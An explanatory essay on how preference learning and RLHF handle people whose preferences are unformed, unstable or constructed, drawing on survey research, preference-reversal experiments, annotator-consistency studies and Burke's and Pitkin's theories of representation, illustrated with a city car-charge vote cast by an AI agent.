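# Learning what principals want when their preferences are unformed or change under deliberation

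## What does it mean to represent someone who has not made up their mind?

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that fits models to people's choices, ratings and comparisons, so that a system can act as those people would want. Companies that make chatbots use it to shape how a model answers. Researchers have also begun to build AI agents that represent a particular person in a public decision. Both uses depend on people having preferences definite enough for a model to learn. On many questions people don't have such preferences yet, because they have never thought about the matter or would see it differently after hearing other people's views.

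Political theorists knew of this problem long before language models existed, since elected politicians also act for people who have no view on most of what comes to a vote. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), still a common starting point, defined representing as making someone "present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes that this leaves the concept underspecified. Theorists disagree about whether a representative makes present a citizen's opinions, her expressed wishes, or her welfare. If she has no opinion or wish, only her welfare is left to represent, and she may well object to someone else deciding what that is.

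A principal is the person or group for whom a system acts. A representative is anyone or anything that acts or speaks for the principal in a decision, such as a member of parliament or a piece of software. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a ranking could mean that the person is disposed to choose one option, likes it more, or judges it better after consideration, and that it carries no information about the person's reasons.

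An interest is what is good for a person, whether or not she now prefers it. Pitkin also recognised a subjective sense, in which a person's interests depend on what she actually wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the literature on political representation has no agreed account of interests that researchers can use, so political scientists have studied expressed preferences instead.

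### A vote on Monday

Suppose a city is considering a charge on cars entering the centre, and one resident has never thought about it. On Friday a survey interviewer calls and asks whether she supports the charge, and she says "no". Suppose also that if she spent the weekend discussing it with other residents, she would end up saying "yes, with exemptions", although in real life nobody, including her, would know this on Friday. On Monday the city holds a vote with three options: no charge, a charge on every car, and a charge with exemptions. An AI agent has to cast her vote for her.

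The agent is hypothetical, but researchers are working on similar ones. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis, studies personalised "digital twins", which are language-model agents that represent a citizen's political preferences. On the platform that *Habermolt* (2026) describes, agents interview their users, write opinions for them and rank candidate statements, and a user may not know about most of the discussions her agent takes part in. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a survey question on how much people trust AI representatives to represent individuals, on a scale from 1 to 10.

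The obvious thing for the agent to learn about the resident by Monday is her current answer. It is easy to collect, she can check that the agent has it right, and it gives a clear vote against the charge. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that researchers also usually score models against people's survey answers. This treats the model as a delegate, a representative who does what the principal says she wants, and leaves aside the trustee, who uses their own judgement of what serves her. The drawback is that the resident said no after perhaps five seconds' thought.

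Her answer after discussion points to a different vote, for the charge with exemptions. She has thought more about this answer, and it is still, in some sense, hers. But if the discussion never takes place, the agent has to predict how it would have gone, and the outcome may depend on who else would have taken part.

A charge on every car could be in her interest or against it. Suppose she drives to a night shift in the centre and her son has asthma. The charge would cost her money she may not have, but cleaner air would help her son. Somebody has to weigh one against the other, and if she hasn't, the agent does.

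The remaining option is to represent her as having no view yet. This is the most accurate description of her on Friday, but it helps least in casting a vote. An agent that had learnt she was undecided could abstain, ring her and put the arguments to her, or follow a rule she had approved beforehand. None of these is neutral. Abstaining leaves the decision to people who already hold opinions, and an agent that rings about every item on a council agenda saves her very little effort.

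### Four states of mind behind one "no"

The survey records her "no" but not the state of mind behind it. At least four quite different residents could have given the same answer.

The resident in the example has an unformed preference. She does not rank the options at all, though she will answer when someone asks. When the interviewer rings, she may give an answer that reflects no preference, to be polite or to get off the phone (a non-attitude), or she may form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind (a constructed preference). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, treat the difference as one of degree. On their account, a non-attitude carries no information about a person's values, while a constructed preference carries some, because it reflects the considerations the person gave weight to at that moment.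 They admit that the two overlap a good deal.

Another resident has followed the debate for a year and still cannot rank no charge against a charge with exemptions. The survey had no box for this, so she said "no". Her ranking is incomplete. She is sure that a charge on every car is the worst of the three options, but choosing between the other two means weighing her neighbours' wages against cleaner air, and she finds no common scale for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferential gap" for a pair of options where a person prefers neither and does not find them equally good either. Slightly improving one option can distinguish a gap from a tie. If she found the two exactly equal, cutting the charge by ten pence should make her prefer the charge. If she still can't choose, she did not find them equal. More facts about traffic may not help her decide, and pressing her for an answer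 will produce one that she does not endorse.

Another resident made up her mind years ago but had told nobody before the interviewer rang. Only the agent is uncertain about what she wants, and a well-put question removes that uncertainty. One familiar design for AI assistants fits this case well. The agent starts with probabilities over what the person might want and updates them as she acts and speaks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar model in which the person does not yet know her own preferences and learns them over time, but her true preference still exists from the start.

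The same design goes wrong for the resident with no preference. An agent might assign 60% to "she prefers no charge" and 40% to "she prefers the charge", but on Friday both statements are false. At best, the 60% is the chance that she would say "no" if asked.

A resident may also hold a real preference against the charge on Friday and a different one by next spring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways this can happen: she learns something, she reflects, she adapts to what is available to her, her preferences drift, or she sets out to change them. If she comes to support the charge because she learns that the money would pay for her own bus line, her later preference is better informed, which gives the agent a reason to favour it. The agent has no such reason if she comes to support the charge because the city introduced it anyway and she got used to it.

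The resident in the example had no ranking on Friday, so the discussion would give her a first ranking rather than reverse an existing one, even though her answer would change from "no" on Friday to "yes, with exemptions" on Sunday. Her Friday answer may therefore deserve less weight than a settled preference would. Overriding a preference that someone holds needs a justification, and it is less clear that setting aside a non-attitude does.

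### How a model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of training a language model on people's judgements. First, raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers then use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a number, how much people would favour a given answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

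Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the steps slightly differently: the first of his three is teaching the model to follow instructions. He also stresses that RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after the initial training on text, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems.

Fitting a reward model takes a rule that connects numbers to choices. The usual one comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Give option A a reward $r_A$ and option B a reward $r_B$. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then

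$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) models the probability that a person prefers one response to another as the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' unknown rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

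To fit a reward model, developers work backwards from choices to rewards. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) explains that they collect many prompts, each with a winning and a losing answer, and adjust the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 residents pick "no charge" over "charge", the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(73/27), or roughly 1, in favour of "no charge".

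The formula assumes one fixed reward behind every choice. Each option has a single number that stays the same from day to day, from one wording to another, and across all raters when developers pool them, as they almost always do. Any inconsistency counts as noise. One testable consequence is that if people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, they must choose A over C at 6 to 1, because the odds multiply. The formula also leaves no room for a preferential gap, since two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) calls it a widely recognised problem that current methods treat people's preferences as homogeneous and static.

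Suppose 100 people with no view on the charge answer at random and split 50 to 50. The fitted difference between the options is zero. It is also zero for 100 people who have a gap between the options and pick either one because the form requires it, for a town where 50 people firmly want the charge and 50 firmly oppose it, and for people who all said "no" last year and "yes" this year. In every case the two options come out as equally good, which may be nobody's opinion. Some versions let a rater declare a tie, but a tie is still a judgement about how the options compare, and the resident has made no such judgement.

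People without a view don't necessarily split evenly, and survey researchers have found since the 1960s that their answers can be very unstable. If the interviewer mentions the cost first and 73 out of 100 of them say "no", the fitted difference is the same as for 100 residents who had argued about the charge for a year and ended up 73 to 27 against.

How much it matters whether a person already has a preference depends on the task. Ghafouri and colleagues write that RLHF assumes that each person has one, and grant that this is reasonable for many tasks where one output is clearly better than the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that, instead of reporting their own wants, raters typically answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, which a person can judge without any stake in the answer. This defence is much weaker for an agent that votes on a car charge. No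 instructions make "no charge" the correct response, so the agent can follow the resident's preference only if she has one.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) describes training on a sample of judgements as a form of representation, because a limited number of raters judge a limited number of questions and the trained model must stand for the preferences of a whole population. Juries and legislatures are also small groups that decide for many people, which raises the same worry about whether their decisions match what the population prefers.

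Qiu works in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and proves how large a sample is enough to make the match close. In the bound for yes-or-no questions, halving the tolerated error requires somewhat more than four times as many judgements. The proofs assume that each individual has a complete ordering of the outcomes on every issue, so the model doesn't cover the resident as she is on Friday. With a bigger sample of people like her, we would only know more precisely what such people say when an interviewer calls.

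## Does human feedback record preferences that people already had?

The Bradley-Terry formula treats each comparison as a noisy measurement of a reward that existed before anyone asked. The simplest way to check this is to ask the same person the same question twice. If her answer changes although nothing relevant has happened, either she had no settled preference or the question measured it poorly. Survey researchers ran this check on American voters in the 1950s. Psychologists later kept the options the same and varied how they asked about them. Machine-learning researchers have begun to apply both checks to the ratings used to train reward models.

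### Voters who switch sides

The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin each time.

Converse could predict people's 1960 answers as well from their 1956 answers as from their 1958 answers. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have been closer to those of 1960. In 1964 he proposed instead that some people hold a fixed opinion on a question and everyone else answers at random.

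Converse's model implied that anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, so their second answer should not predict their third. He tested this on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Among people who had switched, the model predicted a correlation of zero between the second and third answers, and he found 0.004. The people who had not switched were a mixture of those with firm opinions and those who had given the same answer twice by chance. For them the model predicted 0.47, and he found 0.49. He estimated that fewer than a fifth of voters had a real opinion on that question. The other questions fit the model less closely, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

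*Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) describes Converse's respondents as answering questions they had no view on to indulge the interviewer. It also reports the main reply to Converse. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most people's attitudes are stable but the questions are vague, so the same attitude produces different answers on different days. Converse had some evidence against this. People who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same standard questions about it. The wording was evidently clear enough for them, although people who follow a subject may find vague questions about it easier to interpret.

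Zaller and Feldman suspected that many people who waver have too many thoughts on a question rather than none. They interviewed 457 Americans by telephone in May 1987, and 360 of them again in June, about guaranteed living standards, aid to black Americans, and the level of government services. Half the sample was asked to say what came to mind before answering each question, and the other half immediately afterwards. Almost everyone in the first group made relevant remarks, with an average of about four per issue. About 40% of people gave reasons on both sides within one interview, and about two-thirds did so across the two interviews.

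On this account, a person holds conflicting considerations and builds an answer from whichever ones the question brings to mind. Suppose the resident with the night shift and the asthmatic son has five considerations about the car charge. Her son's lungs, quieter streets and money for buses count in favor, while the cost of driving to work and her distrust of the council count against. If one of the five comes to mind at random and decides her answer, she says "yes" 60% of the time. Asked on two separate occasions, she gives the same answer 52% of the time, barely more often than if she tossed a coin. If three come to mind and she goes with the majority, she says "yes" 70% of the time and repeats her answer 58% of the time. If she considers all five, she always says "yes". Only the number of considerations she thinks of before answering differs between these cases.

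Zaller and Feldman could not settle whether people answer from one dominant consideration or add up several, though their evidence leaned towards the first. They also couldn't tell how much people cared about the reasons they gave. Their respondents were unusually consistent, probably because the interviews were only a month apart and everyone had to talk the issue through, so there was less instability to explain than in most studies. Zaller went on to develop the idea that people sample from their considerations, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply that later version to people who rate AI outputs.

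### Gamblers who choose one bet and price the other higher

In experiments on preference reversals, people's answers change in a predictable direction when the experimenter changes the form of the question. This pattern is harder to explain as carelessness than a voter's wavering, which might be just that.

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose between paired bets and later price each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other offered a small chance of a larger one. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

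Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* gives an example from a repeat of the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where each chip was worth 25 cents. The safer bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

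Someone who answers like this can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she values the riskier bet at \$4 and the safer one at \$3, but prefers the safer one when she has to choose. An experimenter can sell her the riskier bet for \$4, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for \$3, leaving her with no bet and a dollar less. According to Slovic, some participants kept to their answers even though the experimenters could exploit them in this way.

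Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people follow different steps in the two tasks. Because a price is a sum of money, a person setting one starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it down for the odds and the possible loss. She usually adjusts too little, so she sets too high a price on a bet with a large prize. When she chooses between two bets, she has no obvious amount to start from, and the chance of winning counts for more.

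Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect. Slovic recounts that David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed a study to address them, but the reversals remained. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only 10% of reversals came from people whose choices were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the other 90%, choosing and pricing produced different orderings of the same options, mostly because people overpriced the bet with the big prize. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, which are harder to price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

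The same thing happens with public policy. In one study that Slovic reviews, 67% of people chose the road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. The researchers gave other groups the same problem with one number missing and asked them to fill in the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of those answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Whether a city concluded that people wanted safety or savings would therefore depend on which question it asked. Developers who train reward models face a similar decision, since some collect choices between two answers and others collect scores on a scale.

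Slovic concluded that people have no master list of preferences to consult for complex or unfamiliar options. They put a preference together when asked, and how they are asked affects which considerations go into it. Overpricing means only that the price and the choice disagree, not that the choice was the true preference and the price a distortion of it.

This evidence has limits. In the casino pair the bets had the same average value, and a preference between near-equals is much easier to reverse than one between a good job and a bad one. Reversals also disappeared in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Perhaps these people had an underlying preference all along and needed a reason to work it out. Or perhaps they learned to be consistent by trading, in which case they still constructed their final preferences, but more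 carefully. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. In either case, a person who rates chatbot answers usually gets one quick look and faces no penalty for contradicting herself.

### The same checks on AI training data

Ghafouri and colleagues sort the answers of annotators, the people who rate data for training AI, into four types: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences. A measurement artefact is an answer that reflects a fault in the procedure, as when an annotator misreads the scale. A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, though it may not yet be firm. The researchers recommend leaving out or downweighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where preferences are constructed, fixing the procedure where it causes artefacts, and training on genuine preferences.

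To tell these apart, they propose asking about the same thing under conditions that shouldn't matter. An annotator could rate the same item on another day, or in other words, or with the two answers in reverse order. Researchers could also look at whether her ratings of different items that involve the same value fit together. Write $r_a(x, c)$ for the rating that annotator $a$ gives to item $x$ under conditions $c$. Her consistency over time is the share of repeated items on which she gives the same answer under $c_1$ and $c_2$, two conditions that differ only in the date:

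$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[r_a(x, c_1) = r_a(x, c_2)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of repeated items, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On a 100-point scale, answers up to 15 points apart count as a match. Choosing at random between two options would give a score near 0.5.

None of these checks detects an annotator who reliably answers a different question from the one asked. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Researchers need interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to discover that annotators interpret the question differently.

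Ghafouri and colleagues applied the checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful various prompts were. Neither dataset was built for this purpose, so the researchers used software that compares the meanings of texts to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

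Both figures include pairs where different scores may be reasonable. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had the same prompt but only 65 had the same reply, so in about half the annotator was scoring two different answers. A robustness check in the appendix counts nearly 44,000 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The paper does not reconcile this with the 683. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved prompts that the researchers judged to differ in harmfulness.

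The narrower comparisons are more informative. In PRISM, 44 cases had the same prompt, reply and model, but scores between 15 and 90 points apart. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case of a constructed preference, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because she saw it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

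These proportions depend on the researchers' judgement of which topics a person could plausibly have a preference about. They classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude, largely because they could think of no reason for a person to care about either. The strong link they report between topic and type is therefore partly a result of how they classified the ratings. Since they examined only inconsistent cases, the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

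The cases also include few questions of value, which worry Ghafouri and colleagues most. Only 4 of the 44 cases concerned values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. Another 26 were factual questions or pleasantries such as greetings. PRISM therefore provides little evidence about whether someone like the resident would contradict herself over a car charge.

PluriHarms comes closer to that question, because judging harm involves values. Three pairs of prompts contained the same request in different words, which allowed 281 comparisons between an annotator's two scores. The scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic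 shutdown. About a quarter of annotators gave that pair scores more than 30 points apart, compared with only 5% for a harmless pair about executives at Goldman Sachs. A follow-up survey also found some sensitivity to wording, but it had only 15 participants.

Most annotators were fairly consistent when the wording changed, but a substantial minority were not. Seven pairs of prompts, three of them equivalent, are too few to estimate how large that minority would be on other subjects.

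### What happens when inconsistent annotators are left out

To find out whether this affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, measured how much an annotator's scores varied within a theme, and divided that by the variation expected in a random sample of the same number of her scores across all themes. A ratio near 1 means her scores within a theme were as scattered as her scores in general. Most annotators had ratios below 1, so their ratings had at least some structure.

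Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than those in the less consistent half. The abstract presents this gap as the shift that comes from filtering out inconsistent annotators, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

The paper's other main result is that filtering flips the majority judgement of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority, counting scores above 50 as harmful. The majority differed from the one obtained by drawing from everyone on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The paper doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. They add up to 28, which would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If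 that is where the figure comes from, leaving out the inconsistent annotators changes about 11% of labels, and the rest of the 18.6% comes from leaving out the consistent ones. It would also help to know how many labels change when half the annotators are dropped at random, since a prompt that divides people evenly can flip just because of who was sampled.

The ratio can also rise because prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives 20 to a question about which household objects to keep away from someone at risk of self-harm, and 95 to a request for methods, gets a high ratio. An annotator who gives 95 to both gets a low ratio and a higher average score. The researchers found that less consistent annotators were more lenient, and took this as a sign of systematic bias. But the same pattern would appear if some of the "inconsistent" annotators were drawing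 finer distinctions. The direct comparisons of identical or reworded items are therefore better evidence of unstable judgement than the ratio.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predict who will be inconsistent. A company is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by screening out a few bad raters. Some of the inconsistencies could still be ordinary lapses of attention, and scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting look a lot like lapses. The cause may hardly matter for training a reward model, since a careless score and a non-attitude are equally uninformative. It does matter for representing somebody, because a careless person may have a preference that she would report if she slowed down, whereas a person with no view has nothing to report yet.

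Averaging over thousands of ratings cancels random errors, but not an effect of wording that pushes everyone the same way. The paper concedes that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting by consistency produces a better reward model. The simplest consistency check is fairly cheap. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of items adds \$250 to a \$5,000 annotation budget.

### Three towns that split 60 to 40

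Asking people the same question more than once can help show how firm their preferences are. For example, 60% of residents might pick A over B in each of three towns. In the divided town, 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. In the wavering town, every resident picks A with probability 0.6 each time someone asks. In the mostly undecided town, 20% firmly prefer A and the other 80% pick A or B at random with equal odds, so half of them, another 40% of the town, also pick A.

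A developer who asks once gets the same data from all three. The fitted difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A. Suppose she asks everyone again, and each person's second answer is independent of the first, apart from any fixed preference that person has.

| Town | A both times | B both times | Changed answer | Repeated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
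| Wavering | 36% | 16% | 48% | 52% |
| Mostly undecided | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

In the wavering town, for example, a person picks A twice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B twice with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so 52% repeat their answer. In the mostly undecided town, the firm 20% always repeat their answer and half of the other 80% do so by chance, so the total is 20% + 40% = 60%.

The divided town is easy to identify, but telling the other two apart takes more people. With 100 residents in each town, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 8 percentage points, but with 400 it rarely would.

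The difference affects what a representative should do. The divided town has a real conflict, and whoever decides for it must choose between two groups or find a compromise. In the wavering town, everyone mildly favours A. In the mostly undecided town, a fifth of the people want A and the rest have expressed no preference, so reporting "60% support" would overstate the number who prefer A by a factor of three.

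Two rounds aren't always enough to tell two towns apart. Suppose half the residents of a fourth town pick A with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4. Overall, 60% pick A and 60% repeat their answer, as in the mostly undecided town, but here everyone leans one way or the other. Converse and Achen disagreed about a similar ambiguity, since people answering at random and people with real but loosely expressed leanings can switch answers about equally often. A third round barely helps, since 30% would pick A all three times in the mostly undecided town and 28.8% in the fourth. Over five rounds, 22.5% and 16.9% would pick A every time, but few people will answer the same question five times.

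The second round is also harder to interpret in practice than in the table. People remember what they said and may want to appear consistent. If everyone in the mostly undecided town repeated their first answer from memory, the town would look the same as the divided one. Asking may also create the preference that is then recorded in the second round. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes elicitation as an intervention in how preferences form, and cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A changed answer is therefore better evidence than a repeated one. Someone who reverses her answer within a week for no apparent reason probably had no firm preference in the first place, while someone who repeats it may have had one before the first question or formed it only afterward.

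### Can a better noise model solve the problem?

Economists have long used random-utility models to describe people who answer differently on different days. In these models, each option has a fixed value for a person, a random amount is added each time she chooses, and she picks the option with the highest total. The Bradley-Terry formula is one such model. A defender of current practice could therefore say that variable answers are expected, and that someone who picks A 60% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the model measures correctly.

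This reply is right for the wavering town, because a difference of 0.41 describes every resident. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. They consider it defensible to train on a weak preference for A if an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts.

In the divided town, the figure of 0.41 describes nobody. A developer can fix this by giving each person her own reward values and asking each of them more than once. The same fix largely works in the mostly undecided town, where the model would assign a large reward difference to the firm 20% and a difference near zero to everyone else. It would even handle an annotator who scores every prompt lower than her colleagues do, with a single adjustment for how she uses the scale. This weakens one of the paper's arguments, that standard noise models are poorly suited to the leniency of inconsistent annotators. The random-utility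 reply therefore succeeds against much of the statistical complaint as long as developers collect repeated answers, but most don't. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same thing twice.

Repeated answers don't solve the whole problem. Suppose 100 people with no view on the car charge hear about its cost first, and 73 say "no". Another 100 similar people hear about children's asthma first, and 73 say "yes". A model with a term for the order of the arguments would fit both groups very well, with an effect of about one unit of reward in each direction. A developer who wants to know what these people prefer must still decide which order to treat as neutral, or whether to average the two results. The average is exactly zero, and it is no more their real opinion than either group's result. Choosing and pricing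 raise the same difficulty. A statistician can estimate how far the two methods diverge, but can't tell from that estimate which one a representative should follow.

Repeating the question also doesn't distinguish a resident who has never thought about the charge from one who has thought about it for a year and is still torn, if both pick each option half the time. Converse considered whether his random answerers might be torn, and argued that a slight change to the question would push a torn person toward one option but leave a person with no view answering at random. The later work on constructed preferences makes that test less reliable, because people with no view can also respond strongly to a change of wording.

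Asking for reasons may work better. When Zaller and Feldman had people say what came to mind before they answered, many gave arguments on both sides, which no pattern of yes and no answers would have revealed. The resident who has spent a year considering the charge could explain what she is torn between, while the one who has never considered it would have less to say, although she might start forming a view as she spoke.

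## What does a representative owe to people whose views are unformed?

In November 1774 Bristol elected two members of parliament who disagreed about what they owed their voters. One said his will ought to be subservient to theirs. The other, Edmund Burke, said he would hear them out and then vote as he judged right. The first was offering to be a delegate, and Burke a trustee.

The two men were arguing about voters who already had opinions. Many voters have no opinion on a given question, and they often form one by listening to politicians, including their own representative. This weakens some of the classic arguments more than others.

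### The case for obedience and Burke's reply

Voters have good reasons to want a delegate. A representative votes on taxes and laws that other people must pay and follow, so those people have a strong claim to decide how she votes. She also has a career and a party to think about, and clear instructions leave her less room to serve them while claiming to serve her voters. Voters can easily check whether she followed an instruction, but if she promised only good judgement, she could defend almost any vote.

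These reasons apply differently to someone with no view. If a resident says "no" to a car charge only because an interviewer phoned and asked, a councillor who obeys that answer isn't really letting her decide. But the worry about self-interest gets worse, because the councillor has more discretion when the resident has no view.

Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774) argues against binding a representative to his constituents' instructions. Lawmaking is a matter of reason and judgement, Burke says, and binding instructions settle the question before anyone has debated it. One group then deliberates while another decides, perhaps three hundred miles from where the arguments take place. Burke still holds that a representative should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and put their interest before his own, and he grants that if government were a matter of will, the voters'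 will should prevail.

How much this proves depends on whether a question calls for judgement or will, and most political decisions involve both. Whether a car charge would reduce asthma attacks is a question of judgement, and a councillor who has studied the evidence may well know better than her voters. How much money a family should give up for cleaner air is closer to a question of will, so by Burke's own concession the family has the better claim.

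Burke's complaint about deciding before discussing fits undecided people well, since they would be giving instructions before they had heard either side. But it doesn't show that the representative should decide alone after the discussion, because voters could also hear the arguments and then instruct him. Distance made that difficult in 1774, and today the main obstacle is that few people have time to follow every vote.

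Burke also denied that he represented only Bristol. Parliament, he said, was the assembly of one nation with one interest, and its members should not act on a local interest or a hasty local opinion that was plainly opposed to the good of everyone else. A trustee of this kind may therefore know exactly what would benefit a constituent and still vote against it.

### Opinions that voters will hold in five years

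Six years later Burke had to defend his record to his Bristol constituents in *A Speech of Edmund Burke, Esq. at the Guildhall, in Bristol* (1780). He answered complaints that he seldom visited and had taken the wrong side on Irish trade, imprisonment for debt and the rights of Catholics.

Burke did a surprising amount for constituents he thought were mistaken about debt. The law let a creditor keep an insolvent debtor in prison for life, and Lord Beauchamp had proposed a bill to let courts decide instead. Bristol petitioned against the bill. Burke supported the bill, but he presented the petition, strongly recommended that the House consider it, asked a government law officer to look into it at once, and tried to get every objection answered in committee. He also persuaded Beauchamp to wait a week. The Speaker fell ill, the week became a fortnight, and anti-Catholic riots then pushed the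 bill off the agenda. Burke told his voters that he deeply regretted the delay.

Burke thought the petitioning merchants had misunderstood the choice before them. They were comparing the bill with the old law, under which creditors could hold their debtors indefinitely. In practice Parliament emptied the prisons every few years because it had no room for so many debtors, so the real alternative to the bill was another mass release. If Burke was right about this, the merchants might have changed their minds once they understood it, and his vote against their petition would have been closer to the opinion they would have formed with better information.

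Burke had supported trade concessions to Ireland that Bristol, his constituency, opposed. Britain later made much larger concessions under threat from armed Irish volunteers. Burke told his constituents that he had served their interest against their opinions, and that he had looked to "such opinions as you and I must have five years hence".

This is a more promising standard for undecided voters than his own conscience, since it gives them a part in the judgement. But "must have" could mean the opinions events will lead people to hold or the opinions they ought to hold. Anyone can test a claim about what people will think by waiting. Burke believed he had passed this test on the American war, where he said time had brought everyone to one opinion. Still, a politician defending himself is likely to pick the cases in which his critics came to agree with him. And a correct forecast doesn't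 always justify a decision, since people sometimes accept a bad policy because they have got used to it. If the standard is what people ought to think, the representative is again relying on his own judgement.

Burke did not persuade Bristol's voters. According to the editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he could not win in 1780, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, which he held until he retired in 1794. Because of the safe seat, the voters who stopped him representing Bristol couldn't remove him from Parliament.

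Burke's wider theory made voters' opinions even less important. Great Thinkers' *The Concept of Representation* describes his ideal representatives as an elite who discover what is best for the nation, on the grounds that most people were not made to think or act without guidance. It adds that, in his view, Birmingham could have "virtual" representation in parliament even though it elected no members. On this theory, a town has interests whether or not its people vote, and members elected elsewhere can look after them. Such a theory applies easily to undecided people because it doesn't depend on their opinions. The main reason to distrust it is that it can also justify ignoring people who have made up their minds.

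### Pitkin's condition

Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* that the delegate and trustee views each get something right about what representing means. If a member of parliament regularly did the opposite of what her constituents wanted, we would hesitate to say that she represented them, however wise her votes were. But if she only passed on their answers, she would be more like a messenger than a representative.

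Pitkin argues that representing people means acting in their interest, in a manner responsive to them. The representative must use some discretion, and the people she represents must also be capable of judgement, or she would simply be taking care of them as a parent does a small child. Because both sides can judge, they may disagree, but disagreement should not be the norm. A representative must not be persistently at odds with her constituents' wishes unless she has good reason in terms of their interest, and she owes them an explanation of why their wishes and interest diverge.

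An election alone doesn't meet this condition. Pitkin called authorisation (how representatives gain power) and accountability (how they answer for it) the formal side of representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they provide no standard for how well a representative behaves. An election gives a councillor the right to vote on the car charge and lets residents remove her later, but neither fact helps her choose between the options.

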